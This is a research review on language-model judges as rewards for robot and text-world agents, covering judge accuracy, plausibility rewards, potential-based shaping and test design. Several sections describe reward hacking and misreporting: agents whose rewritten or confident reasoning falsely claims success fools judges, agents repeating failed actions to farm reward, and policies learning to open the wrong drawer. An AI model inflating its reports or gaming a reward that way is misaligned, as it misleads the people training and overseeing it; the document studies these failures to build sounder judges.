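Five of the judges in FailBench were general models that their developers had trained further on robot failures. All five scored lower on average than the original models, by between 0.2 points for Guardian and 8.8 for ViFailback-8B. Guardian did beat its original model on the two collections that came from its own developers, but without those two it fell behind by about four points.

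Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, evaluates a newer judge with 27 billion parameters. After training on 52,598 records of robot episodes, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm. Training did not improve its performance on episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where the trained judge had an AUROC of 0.890 and the original model 0.900. AUROC is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

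These are the developer's own figures, but they fit the pattern in FailBench. They also resemble the results for Banerjee's judge in ScienceWorld, which learned the game's refusals almost perfectly from other variations of the same tasks. A judge can become very accurate in the setting where it will be used, provided someone first collects labelled attempts there.

### When the judge trusts the agent's account

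The judges in FailBench saw only the instruction and the images. Many judges, including the one in RLAnything, also read the agent's reasoning, which is another possible source of error. The Joint Research Team also mentions this problem, citing a study of web-browsing agents.

In *Gaming the Judge*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) collected 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, such as shopping and booking a room. Each record contained the agent's actions, its written reasoning and screenshots of the pages. The researchers rewrote the reasoning to give a more favorable account, left the actions and screenshots unchanged, and asked nine vision-language models whether the task had succeeded. Since only the reasoning changed, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the rewriting.

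In one example, an agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged this a failure. When the agent's reasoning included the false claim that it had selected March 30, Gemini judged the attempt a success, although the recorded click was still on March 31.

The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge calls successful. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase. For GPT-4o, the reported changes imply that the rate rose from about 29% to about 56%. The rewritten reasoning affected stronger models less, but one kind of rewriting still raised the rate by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for o4-mini, which more than doubled o4-mini's rate. A confident tone without false claims had a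 smaller effect, typically 5 to 10 points.

In this experiment, another model produced the misleading accounts by rewriting the agents' reasoning afterwards. In a smaller experiment, though, Khalifa and colleagues ran two agents based on GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling one to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points.

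Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning helped only partly, cutting the increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate from 27 points to 18. Hiding the reasoning removes the problem, but judges then recognized fewer of the real successes, about 13 points fewer for o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble interpreting the actions without an explanation. A judge that ignores the reasoning therefore loses useful evidence when the account is honest.

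The study doesn't cover robots, and most of the judges it tested are now old. But a judge of robot tasks may rely more on the agent's account, because it is harder to see whether a peg is in its hole than whether a date is selected.

### Weak sight or trust in the story?

A judge that approves a failed attempt may have misread the images or relied on the agent's claim of success. Better cameras might help with the first problem, but they won't help if the judge doesn't use the images.

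FailBench and *Gaming the Judge* each isolate one of these causes. The judges in FailBench aren't given the agent's reasoning, so their errors on assembly can't come from relying on it. In *Gaming the Judge*, the verdicts changed even though the web screenshots stayed the same, so poor image perception alone can't explain the change. Astra's mistake with the mug could involve both causes, because Astra interpreted the image and also had information about what it had been trying to do.

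Khalifa and colleagues made one comparison that brings the two causes together. They replaced each screenshot with a written description by GPT-5-mini and repeated the test with GPT-4o as the judge:

| GPT-4o's false positive rate | Original reasoning | False claims of progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With screenshots | about 29% | about 56% | 27.3 points |
| With written descriptions | about 23% | about 41% | 17.5 points |

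The written descriptions reduced the effect by only about a third, so poor vision doesn't fully explain it. GPT-4o also accepted the agent's claims over text it could read. The comparison isn't exact, because a description can leave out the detail that exposes a false claim, such as which date is selected.

Even in a text world, a true sentence in the transcript helps only if the judge gives it more weight than the agent's account of events. ALFWorld makes this easier than a web page does, because its reply is one short line about the command that just ran.

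For a robot, a fuller comparison would add the simulator's record of where everything is. A judge could assess the same attempt to hang a mug using the agent's account, the camera images, or the exact positions of the handle and the peg. Errors that appeared with the images but not with the positions would come from misreading the images. If the judge had the positions and still approved a failed attempt once the agent claimed success, the problem would be that it relies too much on the agent's claim.

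## What does an agent learn from a plausibility reward?

An agent trained on a plausibility reward learns to take actions that sound right. This is useful as long as those actions also work, as they nearly always do in a text world. In a kitchen where some of them fail, the agent earns the same reward whether or not an action works, so training can make failures more common.

### The pot and the bowl

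Suppose the goal is to warm some soup that is in a large pot. The agent can put the whole pot in the microwave, or it can ladle out a bowlful and heat that. Heating the pot sounds like the direct solution, so a judge that reads only the description gives it 0.9. Heating a bowlful sounds less direct and gets 0.7. But the pot rarely fits in the microwave, so heating it works 5% of the time, while the bowl works 80% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

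| | Whole pot | Bowlful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of success in the kitchen | 5% | 80% |
| **Plausibility × chance, kitchen** | **0.045** | **0.56** |
| Chance of success in a text world | 100% | 100% |
| **Plausibility × chance, text world** | **0.9** | **0.7** |

A plausibility reward is higher for the pot, so the agent learns an action that fails 19 times out of 20. If the reward were plausibility multiplied by the chance of success, the agent would learn the other action instead. SayCan, a robot planner from 2022, ranks actions by a similar product.

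In the text world, both actions work, so the multiplication changes nothing. An agent that learned to prefer the pot would warm the soup every time, so someone comparing the reward with the outcome would find no fault.

A plausibility judge can't supply the 5% chance of success, but the designer doesn't need to estimate it. If the program gives the 0.9 reward only when the soup gets warm, the average reward for trying the pot is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, the same product.

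### Ten failures can pay more than one success

Most reinforcement learning methods add up the rewards over an episode. Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 1 for warm soup. If it heats the bowl and succeeds, it earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. If it tries the pot and fails, it earns 0.9 each time, so two failures earn 1.8 and ten earn 9.

Discounting later rewards, as many methods do, doesn't solve the problem. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, an agent that fails forever earns 0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + …, which adds up to 0.9/(1 − γ). That is more than 1.7 whenever γ is above about 0.47, and designers usually choose values close to 1.

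The agent can earn even more reward by failing ten times and then heating the bowl, for a total of 10.7 without discounting. It would finish the task as often as an honest agent, so its success rate wouldn't show the ten wasted steps.

A judge that reads the history may lower its score after a few failures. But the agent can alternate between actions that each sound reasonable, such as opening the microwave to check on the soup and closing it again.

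This problem is much older than language models. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem with a soccer robot, whose rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring.

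Some designs limit the harm from a plausibility reward. In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues add the episode's result to the reward for every step, so at the judge's default weight of 1, a step in a failed episode never earns more than 0. At a weight of 2, a step the judge approved in a failed episode would earn 1, and a step it rejected in a successful episode would earn −1.

### Rewarding a change in the state

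Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give an agent extra rewards without changing which behavior is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If an action leaves the state unchanged, then s′ = s and the bonus is

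F = γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s)

As long as Φ is at least 0 and γ is at most 1, this is zero or negative. The agent therefore earns nothing for a failed attempt with the pot, however sensible it sounds. (If Φ could be negative and γ were below 1, doing nothing would earn a small bonus.)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential Φ is 0 when the soup is in the pot, 0.4 when a bowlful is ready, 0.7 when the bowl is in the microwave, and 0 again when the episode ends.

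| What the agent does | Bonus | Success reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the pot ten times and fails | 10 × 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fills a bowl and pours it back, ten times | 10 × (0.4 − 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Fills a bowl, puts it in the microwave, warms the soup | 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The bonuses cancel out over a whole episode, because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. They still help during training, since the agent gets 0.4 for filling the bowl long before it first warms the soup.

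Klassen gives the proof in terms of action values. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. With the bonus, this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount and doesn't change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can make the wrong behavior optimal in some environments, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

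A language model could supply the potential by rating how promising each state is. Poor ratings could slow learning, but they wouldn't change which behavior is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The model's ratings then act as a first guess that experience can correct, whereas a plausibility reward keeps reinforcing the same mistake.

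The 1999 result assumes a fixed potential, but a judge that learns alongside the agent, as in RLAnything, would keep changing its ratings. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the result to potentials that vary over time.

### The potential has to come from the true state

The guarantee about failed attempts holds only if Φ depends on the actual state. Suppose a judge instead computes Φ from the agent's account of what happened. The agent tries to put the pot in the microwave, fails, and writes that it succeeded. The pot hasn't moved, but the potential has gone up, so the agent gets a bonus for a false report.

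If the program resets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the agent loses this bonus. But if the final potential also comes from the agent's account, the agent can keep the bonus by ending the episode with a false claim of success. Methods that credit each step separately may also reinforce the false claim before a later step cancels its bonus.

The condition is easy to meet in a text world because the program can read the game's predicates, whereas a robot has to estimate the state from its sensors. Astra's mistake with the mug would have raised the potential too, because the mug seemed to be hanging on the peg when viewed from the head camera.

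### A judge that rewarded empty predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gives a clear case in which a language-model judge's rewards taught an agent very little, even in ALFWorld. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the game's next reply to a command, then measured how well it acted. Their main method compared the prediction with the true reply using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can check whether two meanings are close.

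In two variants, a judge built on Qwen3-235B, a model more than 30 times larger than the agent, replaced this check. The judge received the prediction and the true reply, and assessed whether the prediction showed a real understanding of what the command would do.

| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% |
| Correct format only | 15.1% |
| Judge, score of 0 or 1 | 14.5% |
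| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% |
| Embedding comparison | 32.6% |

Training on the judge's yes-or-no scores was about as useful as rewarding the agent for correct formatting. When the judge could give partial credit, the agent ended up much worse than before training. In one example, the judge gave full marks to a prediction that named no objects and stated only that the next observation would describe what was on a countertop. That is true of almost any visit to a countertop, so the agent could earn the reward without learning anything about the room.

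This judge made the mistake even though it had the correct answer. A judge that scores an action from its description alone has less information.

The study doesn't report how often the judge accepted such predictions, so the low scores may have other causes. The small agent was fragile, and its success rate also collapsed, to 2.9%, when the researchers kept the embedding comparison but stopped filtering out easy training examples. In τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, they used a stronger agent. It scored 31.9% without training, and 31.3% and 33.7% after training with the two judge-based rewards. So the judge's rewards didn't harm every agent, but in both environments they improved performance much less than the embedding comparison did.

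### Why false positives are usually worse than false negatives

A judge can reward a failure (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a success (a false negative). These errors don't do equal damage, mainly because an untrained agent fails far more often than it succeeds.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognizes 8 of those successes. If the judge also approves 5% of the 990 failures, it gives out about 50 false rewards, so about 86% of all rewards go to failures. A stricter judge that misses half the successes but never approves a failure gives out five rewards, all for successes.

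*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared false positives and false negatives by randomly changing rewards in a standard learning algorithm. Performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose, but the agent tolerated false negatives much better. Errors in a plausibility reward may be worse than random ones because they consistently favor the same wrong action, as when the pot gets 0.9 every time.

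*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards from vision-language models in three games. The reward models compared a recording of the agent's behavior with a written instruction and gave higher rewards the more similar the two seemed. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

| Score | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
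|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity reward, Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity reward, ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Reward for novelty, DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Agents with similarity rewards did worse than agents with no extra reward in Minigrid and Crafter, and about the same in Montezuma. Rewarding agents just for reaching unfamiliar situations worked better in all three games.

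The models behind these rewards are small and old, and they made some crude mistakes, such as giving high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with "do not" in front. But Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't depend on a model's mistakes, in which they started from a perfect reward for reaching subgoals and either removed some of the correct rewards or added false ones at random locations. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones, even though each was only 0.1 and the agent could collect it only once.

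Newer models still give false rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) describes mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google designed for robotics. In one, a robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel when the recording ended, but the model gave it 5 out of 5 for placing the monkey. In another, a robot opened a drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate errors, so they don't show how common either kind is.

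False negatives can be serious if a judge rejects every good example of something. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of language models rather than robots, rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both improved at the task after a delay. But if a judge rejects everything in a domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve by training on it.

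### Stricter judges and one-time rewards

If false positives are the bigger problem, the obvious fix is a stricter judge. *VLAW* (2026) uses a small vision-language model to decide whether a robot's attempt succeeded. The model answered "yes" too often when asked directly, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the number of false positives on 40 attempts that they labelled by hand.

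A threshold works only if the judge's confidence rises with the chance of success. In the soup example, a plausibility threshold of 0.8 would keep the reward for the pot, which scores 0.9, and remove it for the bowl, which scores 0.7, even though the bowl is the better action.

Huang and colleagues combine a threshold with a limit on repetition. The agent gets a reward for each instruction only once, and the reward is smaller for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled too often. With both changes, the Pixl2R agent's score rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid but fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter. The changes worked best when combined with the novelty reward, with a Montezuma score of 0.267, compared with 0.174 for novelty alone.

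Giving the reward only once would also stop the agent from earning 9 by failing with the pot ten times. But the agent would still earn 0.9 for the first failure, so it would still prefer the pot.

### Success and failure can rise together

An agent trained on a bad reward may not get worse at the task, at least at first. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a visual reward model called Robometer. Robometer bases its score on the instruction and eight images of the attempt, so the score isn't a pure plausibility reward. But it also rewarded opening the upper drawer, which merely resembled the requested action.

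The table shows how often the policy opened the right drawer and how often it failed by opening the wrong one. In simulation, the simulator's record determined the result. Luo and colleagues ran the policies trained in simulation on the real robot without further training.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
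|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores appears to have worked if one looks only at the success rate. But Robometer was barely better than chance at telling successes from failures involving the wrong drawer, with an AUROC of 0.539. It had seemed accurate before the training because its AUROC across all failures was 0.850, but most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

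Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting behavior. The best policy under that penalty produces outcome x with probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to". An outcome becomes more common if it scores well compared with the outcomes it replaces, even if it scores no higher than success.

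The same thing can happen with the soup. Suppose that before training the agent tries the pot 30% of the time and the bowl 20% of the time. The other 50% of the time, it does something useless that has a plausibility of 0.1.

| | Before training | Mild training (β = 0.4) | Strong training (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the pot | 30% | 61% | 99% |
| Tries the bowl | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| Does something useless | 50% | 14% | about 0% |
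| **Soup gets warm** | **17.5%** | **22.9%** | **5.9%** |

Mild training replaces useless actions with attempts to use the pot or the bowl, so success rises, but failed attempts with the pot roughly double. With strong training, pot attempts replace the bowl attempts as well, and success collapses. A researcher who stopped after mild training would see success improve and miss the later collapse.

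Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would make Robometer's scores reinforce stacking the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

They also repaired the reward by re-rendering the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position. The upper drawer starts partly open, so it looked partly open again even if the robot had pulled it further out, and Robometer no longer gave credit for opening it. After training on these scores, success in the simulator rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it corrects only false rewards for moving the wrong object.

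### Paying only for what the agent achieves

A language model's judgments of what is plausible can still be useful if something else checks the result. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system of this kind, ELLM, and tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step, a language model read a description of the situation and suggested goals, such as chopping down a tree. The agent earned a reward only if a description of what it had just done closely matched one of the goals, and only once per episode for each goal.

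| Type of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Most of the impossible goals were sensible ideas, such as building a house, which Crafter doesn't allow. A plausibility reward could have given the agent credit for trying. ELLM never rewarded these goals, because the agent never achieved them. Requiring achievement was less useful for filtering out inappropriate goals, since almost a third of the rewards were for goals that went against common sense.

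The agent learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent given perfect goals and rewards unlocked nine.

ELLM's descriptions came from the simulator's true state, the same condition that a potential has to meet. Du and colleagues also tried a trained captioning model, which produced many false positives, and performance dropped but remained fairly good. But they used the captions only for actions that had succeeded, so they still relied on the game to rule out failed actions. The result doesn't show that ELLM would work with a captioner that also had to detect failures.

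Huang and colleagues criticize the ELLM experiments for relying on the game's internal state and a simplified set of actions. They report that in the unmodified game, the method did no better than rewards for exploration alone. Their version, ELLM-, used fixed expert instructions instead of a language model's suggestions, so it wasn't an exact replication. But the difference in results is what one would expect if ELLM's original performance depended largely on the simulator's accurate descriptions.

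### When a plausibility reward still helps

RLAnything shows that a mediocre judge can help an agent learn when the game also reports the outcome. Training the agent with a fixed judge raised its success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 39.0% to 51.1%, though the outcome reward could explain that whole gain. When Wang and colleagues trained the judge as well, the agent reached 55.6%. The extra 4.5 points come from changing the judge, but they amount to only about six of the 140 test tasks.

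Plausibility is probably most useful for deciding what to try. In a second stage of the ELLM experiments, Du and colleagues trained new agents on the real reward for a task. When a new agent would otherwise have acted at random, half the time it took an action chosen by the earlier, ELLM-trained agent. Of all the methods they compared, only ELLM had some success on all seven tasks.

In the soup example, this kind of guidance would lead the agent to try both the pot and the bowl instead of wandering around the kitchen. In ten attempts with each, it would probably succeed about eight times with the bowl and at most once with the pot. If only warm soup earns a reward, the agent will learn to use the bowl even though the judge preferred the pot.

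ELLM's language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. They also expect the method to help less with fine manipulation, where it is hard to describe in words what the agent should try.

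## How should a judge be tested before its scores are trusted?

Researchers should have the judge assess the same episodes several times with different evidence, such as a text world's sentences and camera images. The episodes should include plausible actions that fail and odd-sounding actions that work. If the judge does as well with the images as with the sentences, its text-world score carries over. If it does worse, the pattern of mistakes helps show why.

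### The same episode in different forms

When an agent does worse in 3D than in text, as in ALFWorld's oracle comparison, its controller may be part of the cause. A judge doesn't move anything, so researchers can avoid this problem by recording each episode once and varying only what the judge sees. If the robot fails by dropping a mug, the correct verdict is failure in every version.

| Version | What the judge gets besides the goal and the action |
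|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Narration | Sentences in the style of a text world |
| Images | Camera frames |
| True state | Exact positions, sizes and weights |

The judge has to decide whether an action is feasible using only evidence from before the action, but it also needs evidence from afterwards to decide whether the action worked. A simulator can supply the true state directly, but in a real kitchen someone would have to measure the objects and track their positions.

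Suppose a judge scores 95% with the narration and 60% with the images. If it also scores 95% with the true state, it can work out what is possible but misreads the images. If it scores only 60% with the true state, better cameras won't help, and the narration probably revealed the answers. The judge might also struggle with long lists of numbers, since one of GroundAct's agents did worse on heavy objects when given a complete description.

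Some studies have already changed the evidence in this way. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 256 clips for which a simulator had recorded the outcome. It judged 81.6% of them correctly from the true videos, but only 64.5% and 66.4% from two different models' generated videos of the same clips. The judge and the correct answers stayed the same, so the drop came from the videos.

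GPT-5.4 may have read the generated videos correctly, because the videos themselves may have shown the wrong outcome. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a video can look plausible even if the model that generated it hasn't captured the effects of a robot's actions. A judge that reads such a video accurately can still be wrong about what the robot would do.

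A judge's performance also depends on how many frames it sees. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen's trained judge had an AUROC of 0.890 when given ten frames and the final views from any other cameras, but 0.776 when given only the final frame. Judges should therefore be compared on the same evidence. Chen gave the commercial models only four frames, so their results reflect that limit as well as the models' ability.

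### Pairs that differ in one detail

A minimal pair is two test cases that differ in one detail that changes whether the action works. For example, the proposed action in both cases could be "put the casserole dish in the microwave", where the microwave's opening is 30 cm wide. The dish is 26 cm wide in one case and 34 cm in the other.

Both cases in a pair contain the same sentence, so a judge that considers only plausibility gives the same answer twice and is right exactly once. It always scores 50% and never gets both cases right. A judge that flips a coin also averages 50%, but it gets both cases right 25% of the time. Reporting the share of pairs with two correct answers therefore distinguishes the two judges.

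The test also needs actions that sound odd but work, or a judge could do well on the impossible ones just by rejecting anything that sounds odd. "Lift the mug by opening the gripper inside it" sounds wrong because a gripper normally lifts things by closing. But if the mug is 7 cm across on the inside and the gripper opens to 8 cm, the fingers can press against the walls and hold it, though they couldn't reach the walls of a mug 10 cm across.

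Changing the scene while keeping the sentence the same tests feasibility better than Banerjee's one-word cases, which change the action and so mostly test appropriateness.

Testing a judge also requires knowing which actions are impossible, and a robot's failures aren't enough to prove that. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three kinds of robot. Even if its true success rate were 20%, it would fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). A different control program might also succeed where Astra failed, using the same arm. A person guiding the arm by remote control can show that an action is possible. Measurements can show that one is impossible, for example because a dish is wider than the opening it has to fit through.

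### Two questions and a control

The judge should answer separate questions about feasibility and appropriateness. Here are four proposals for warming some leftovers, with the same microwave as before:

| Proposed action | Feasible? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the 26 cm dish in the microwave | Yes | Yes |
| Put the 34 cm dish in the microwave | No | Yes |
| Put the 26 cm dish in the fridge | Yes | No |
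| Put the 34 cm dish in a freezer drawer 30 cm wide | No | No |

A judge that gives a single verdict should reject the last three, but its verdict wouldn't show whether it had accounted for the size of the dish or only for the freezer being cold, as separate answers would.

Researchers should then report balanced accuracy for each question, along with the two shares it averages: successes accepted and failures rejected. In *OSCAR*, most of GPT-5's mistakes were rejected successes. A judge that mostly erred by accepting failures could have the same balanced accuracy but would be a worse source of rewards.

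The control version shows how much a judge can get right without seeing the scene. The judge should score 50% on the casserole pairs, and a higher score would mean that something gives away the answer, such as an object called "large dish". It may score well on appropriateness without any such leak, because no one needs to see the kitchen to know that a fridge won't warm food. In that case, a high score with images would not be evidence that the judge had used them.

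The judge should also be able to answer "can't tell". Chen had one person label 200 public robot videos, and the outcome was ambiguous in 65 of them. Chen's judge was right about 126 of the 135 clear ones, or 93.3%. Its accuracy on all 200 could be from 63% to 95.5%, depending on what happened in the other 65. A record of the true state would settle many of these cases, and testers could then check whether the judge had been right to be unsure.

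If the reward uses the judge's probability rather than a yes-or-no answer, the probabilities need checking too. The probabilities from Chen's judge were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on the robot it was trained on, but by about 15 on unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

### How many cases does the test need?

If a judge's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

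margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is largest when p is 0.5, the score a judge of plausibility would get on the minimal pairs. With 74 cases, the number of one-word cases in Banerjee's test, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/74) = 0.114, or about 11 percentage points. A judge that scores 55% could therefore be guessing, or it could be right about 66% of the time. A margin of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2, or 385 cases after rounding up.

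The same figures apply to balanced accuracy if half the actions are possible and half are impossible. If only 38 of the 385 are impossible, the margin of error grows to about 8 points. Testers need 385 impossible actions, plus a similar number of possible ones, to measure within 5 points the share of impossible actions that the judge catches.

When two judges are compared on the same cases, only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong matter. Banerjee's contrastive training got 69 of the one-word cases right, and conventional training got 64. The result most favorable to contrastive training would be that the two judges differed on only five cases, all in its favor. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). So the test was too small to show that contrastive training is better on these cases.

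Detecting a small improvement takes far more cases. Navasardyan and colleagues needed 2,166 attempts to show that cropping the images helped Gemini. With 385 attempts and the same proportions, cropping would have corrected about 40 wrong verdicts and made about 28 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but cases from one kitchen share the same lighting, cameras and furniture. If cases come in groups of m, and the judge's results within a group have a correlation of ρ, testers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 20 cases per kitchen and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times the original number, or about 1,100 instead of 385.

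Testers should also keep some cases secret until the judge is finished. Chen's published test sets were open to inspection while the judge was being developed, so they aren't a fully blind test.

A large test set doesn't make up for easy cases. On 80 of Chen's episodes, in which a robot had to put a ring on a peg or unclip a cable, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3% from four frames. The best judge in FailBench reached only 60% on assembly, but a colorful ring on a wooden peg is much easier to see than a small part in a socket, so the two results don't show how Astra would do on FailBench's assembly attempts.

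### In defence of text worlds

Physical tests are much slower than text tests. The Joint Research Team found that a single manipulation trial with Astra on a real humanoid robot took over an hour, about 90% of which was Astra's thinking time. At an hour each, 385 trials would take 16 days without a break, with someone holding an emergency stop throughout. Trials would be faster with a person guiding the robot, but still far slower than in ALFWorld's text version, which ran about six training episodes per second in 2020.

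Text worlds also separate reasoning from perception. Wang and colleagues chose text for GroundAct so that "every failure can be attributed to reasoning rather than perception". If a judge reads that a dish is 34 cm wide and an opening is 30 cm wide, and still approves putting the dish through it, poor vision can't be the cause of the error.

Text leaves fewer possible explanations for a model's failure than video does, although a model can also fail in text when a description is long or a game expects unusual wording.

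Text worlds can also include physical limits. GroundAct can store an object's weight, temperature, material and dimensions, so researchers could build the casserole pair in text. If a judge fails that test, even with a short and clear description, it is unlikely to do better from a photograph. Passing shows that the judge can compare two widths once someone has measured them. In a kitchen, it would also have to notice that width matters, estimate it from an image, and allow for the gripper.

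Conclusions about the logic of a task should mostly hold in physical tasks too. In both settings, an agent has to open a closed cupboard before taking out a mug, and cooling water doesn't boil it. ALFWorld's text-trained agent did better in unfamiliar 3D rooms than one trained in 3D, which suggests that knowledge of the steps carries over. A judge's tendency to accept false claims probably carries over too. If it accepts an agent's account over a plain sentence that contradicts it, it is unlikely to reject a false account when the evidence is a blurry image.

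Conclusions about rates, such as a judge's accuracy or false positive rate, need to be checked on physical tasks. Both rates depend on how often plausible actions fail, which a text world's designers decide when they write the rules. A reward that is safe in ALFWorld may therefore not be safe in a kitchen. Any claim about grip, contact or reach also needs a physical check, because a text world either leaves these out or presents them as settled facts.

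Text tests are most useful as a first filter. Researchers can use them to cheaply reject judges that approve impossible actions even when the text states the relevant facts, and save physical trials for the judges that pass.

### When the simulator is wrong

A 3D simulator is cheaper than a robot and records the true state of the simulated world, but the simulation can be inaccurate. The Joint Research Team points out that simulation errors look the same as the agent's own behavior. A badly modeled joint can make an agent appear to succeed, and a contact error can make it appear to fail.

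*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall and pushes the two apart within a single 4-millisecond step. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, it flies out, and the benchmark records a failure.

One study tested robot policies rather than judges. On five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures by a policy called LingBot-VA contained an error caused by a fixed threshold in the collision code. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, although the script had the exact position of every object. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

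Such an error affects the two kinds of judging differently. A judge asked whether the attempt worked should answer "no", because the can is outside the basket. But a judge asked whether a robot can put the can in the basket should answer "yes", and the simulator's label would mark that wrong. A judge trained on these labels could learn that robots can't put cans in baskets. Successful episodes can also contain errors. LingBot-VA had 19 with a contact error, mostly on the can task, where a can that flies out of the basket may land back in it.

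Zhou and colleagues replay each affected episode with the same recorded actions but limit how fast the engine can push the object away. They also report LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks as a range, from 75.8% if every affected episode counts as a failure to 98.5% if every one counts as a success. Testers could report a judge's feasibility score in the same way, counting the doubtful labels first one way and then the other.

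Some label errors come from the definition of success rather than the physics. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task, the simulator counts bacon as cooked once its highest temperature has passed a threshold, even if it later burns. A judge that calls burned bacon a failure would therefore be marked wrong.

Even an accurate simulator may not predict what happens on a robot. According to the Joint Research Team, researchers have shown that simulation predicts real results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but not for long household activities. A reward for each step would be most useful in those long activities.

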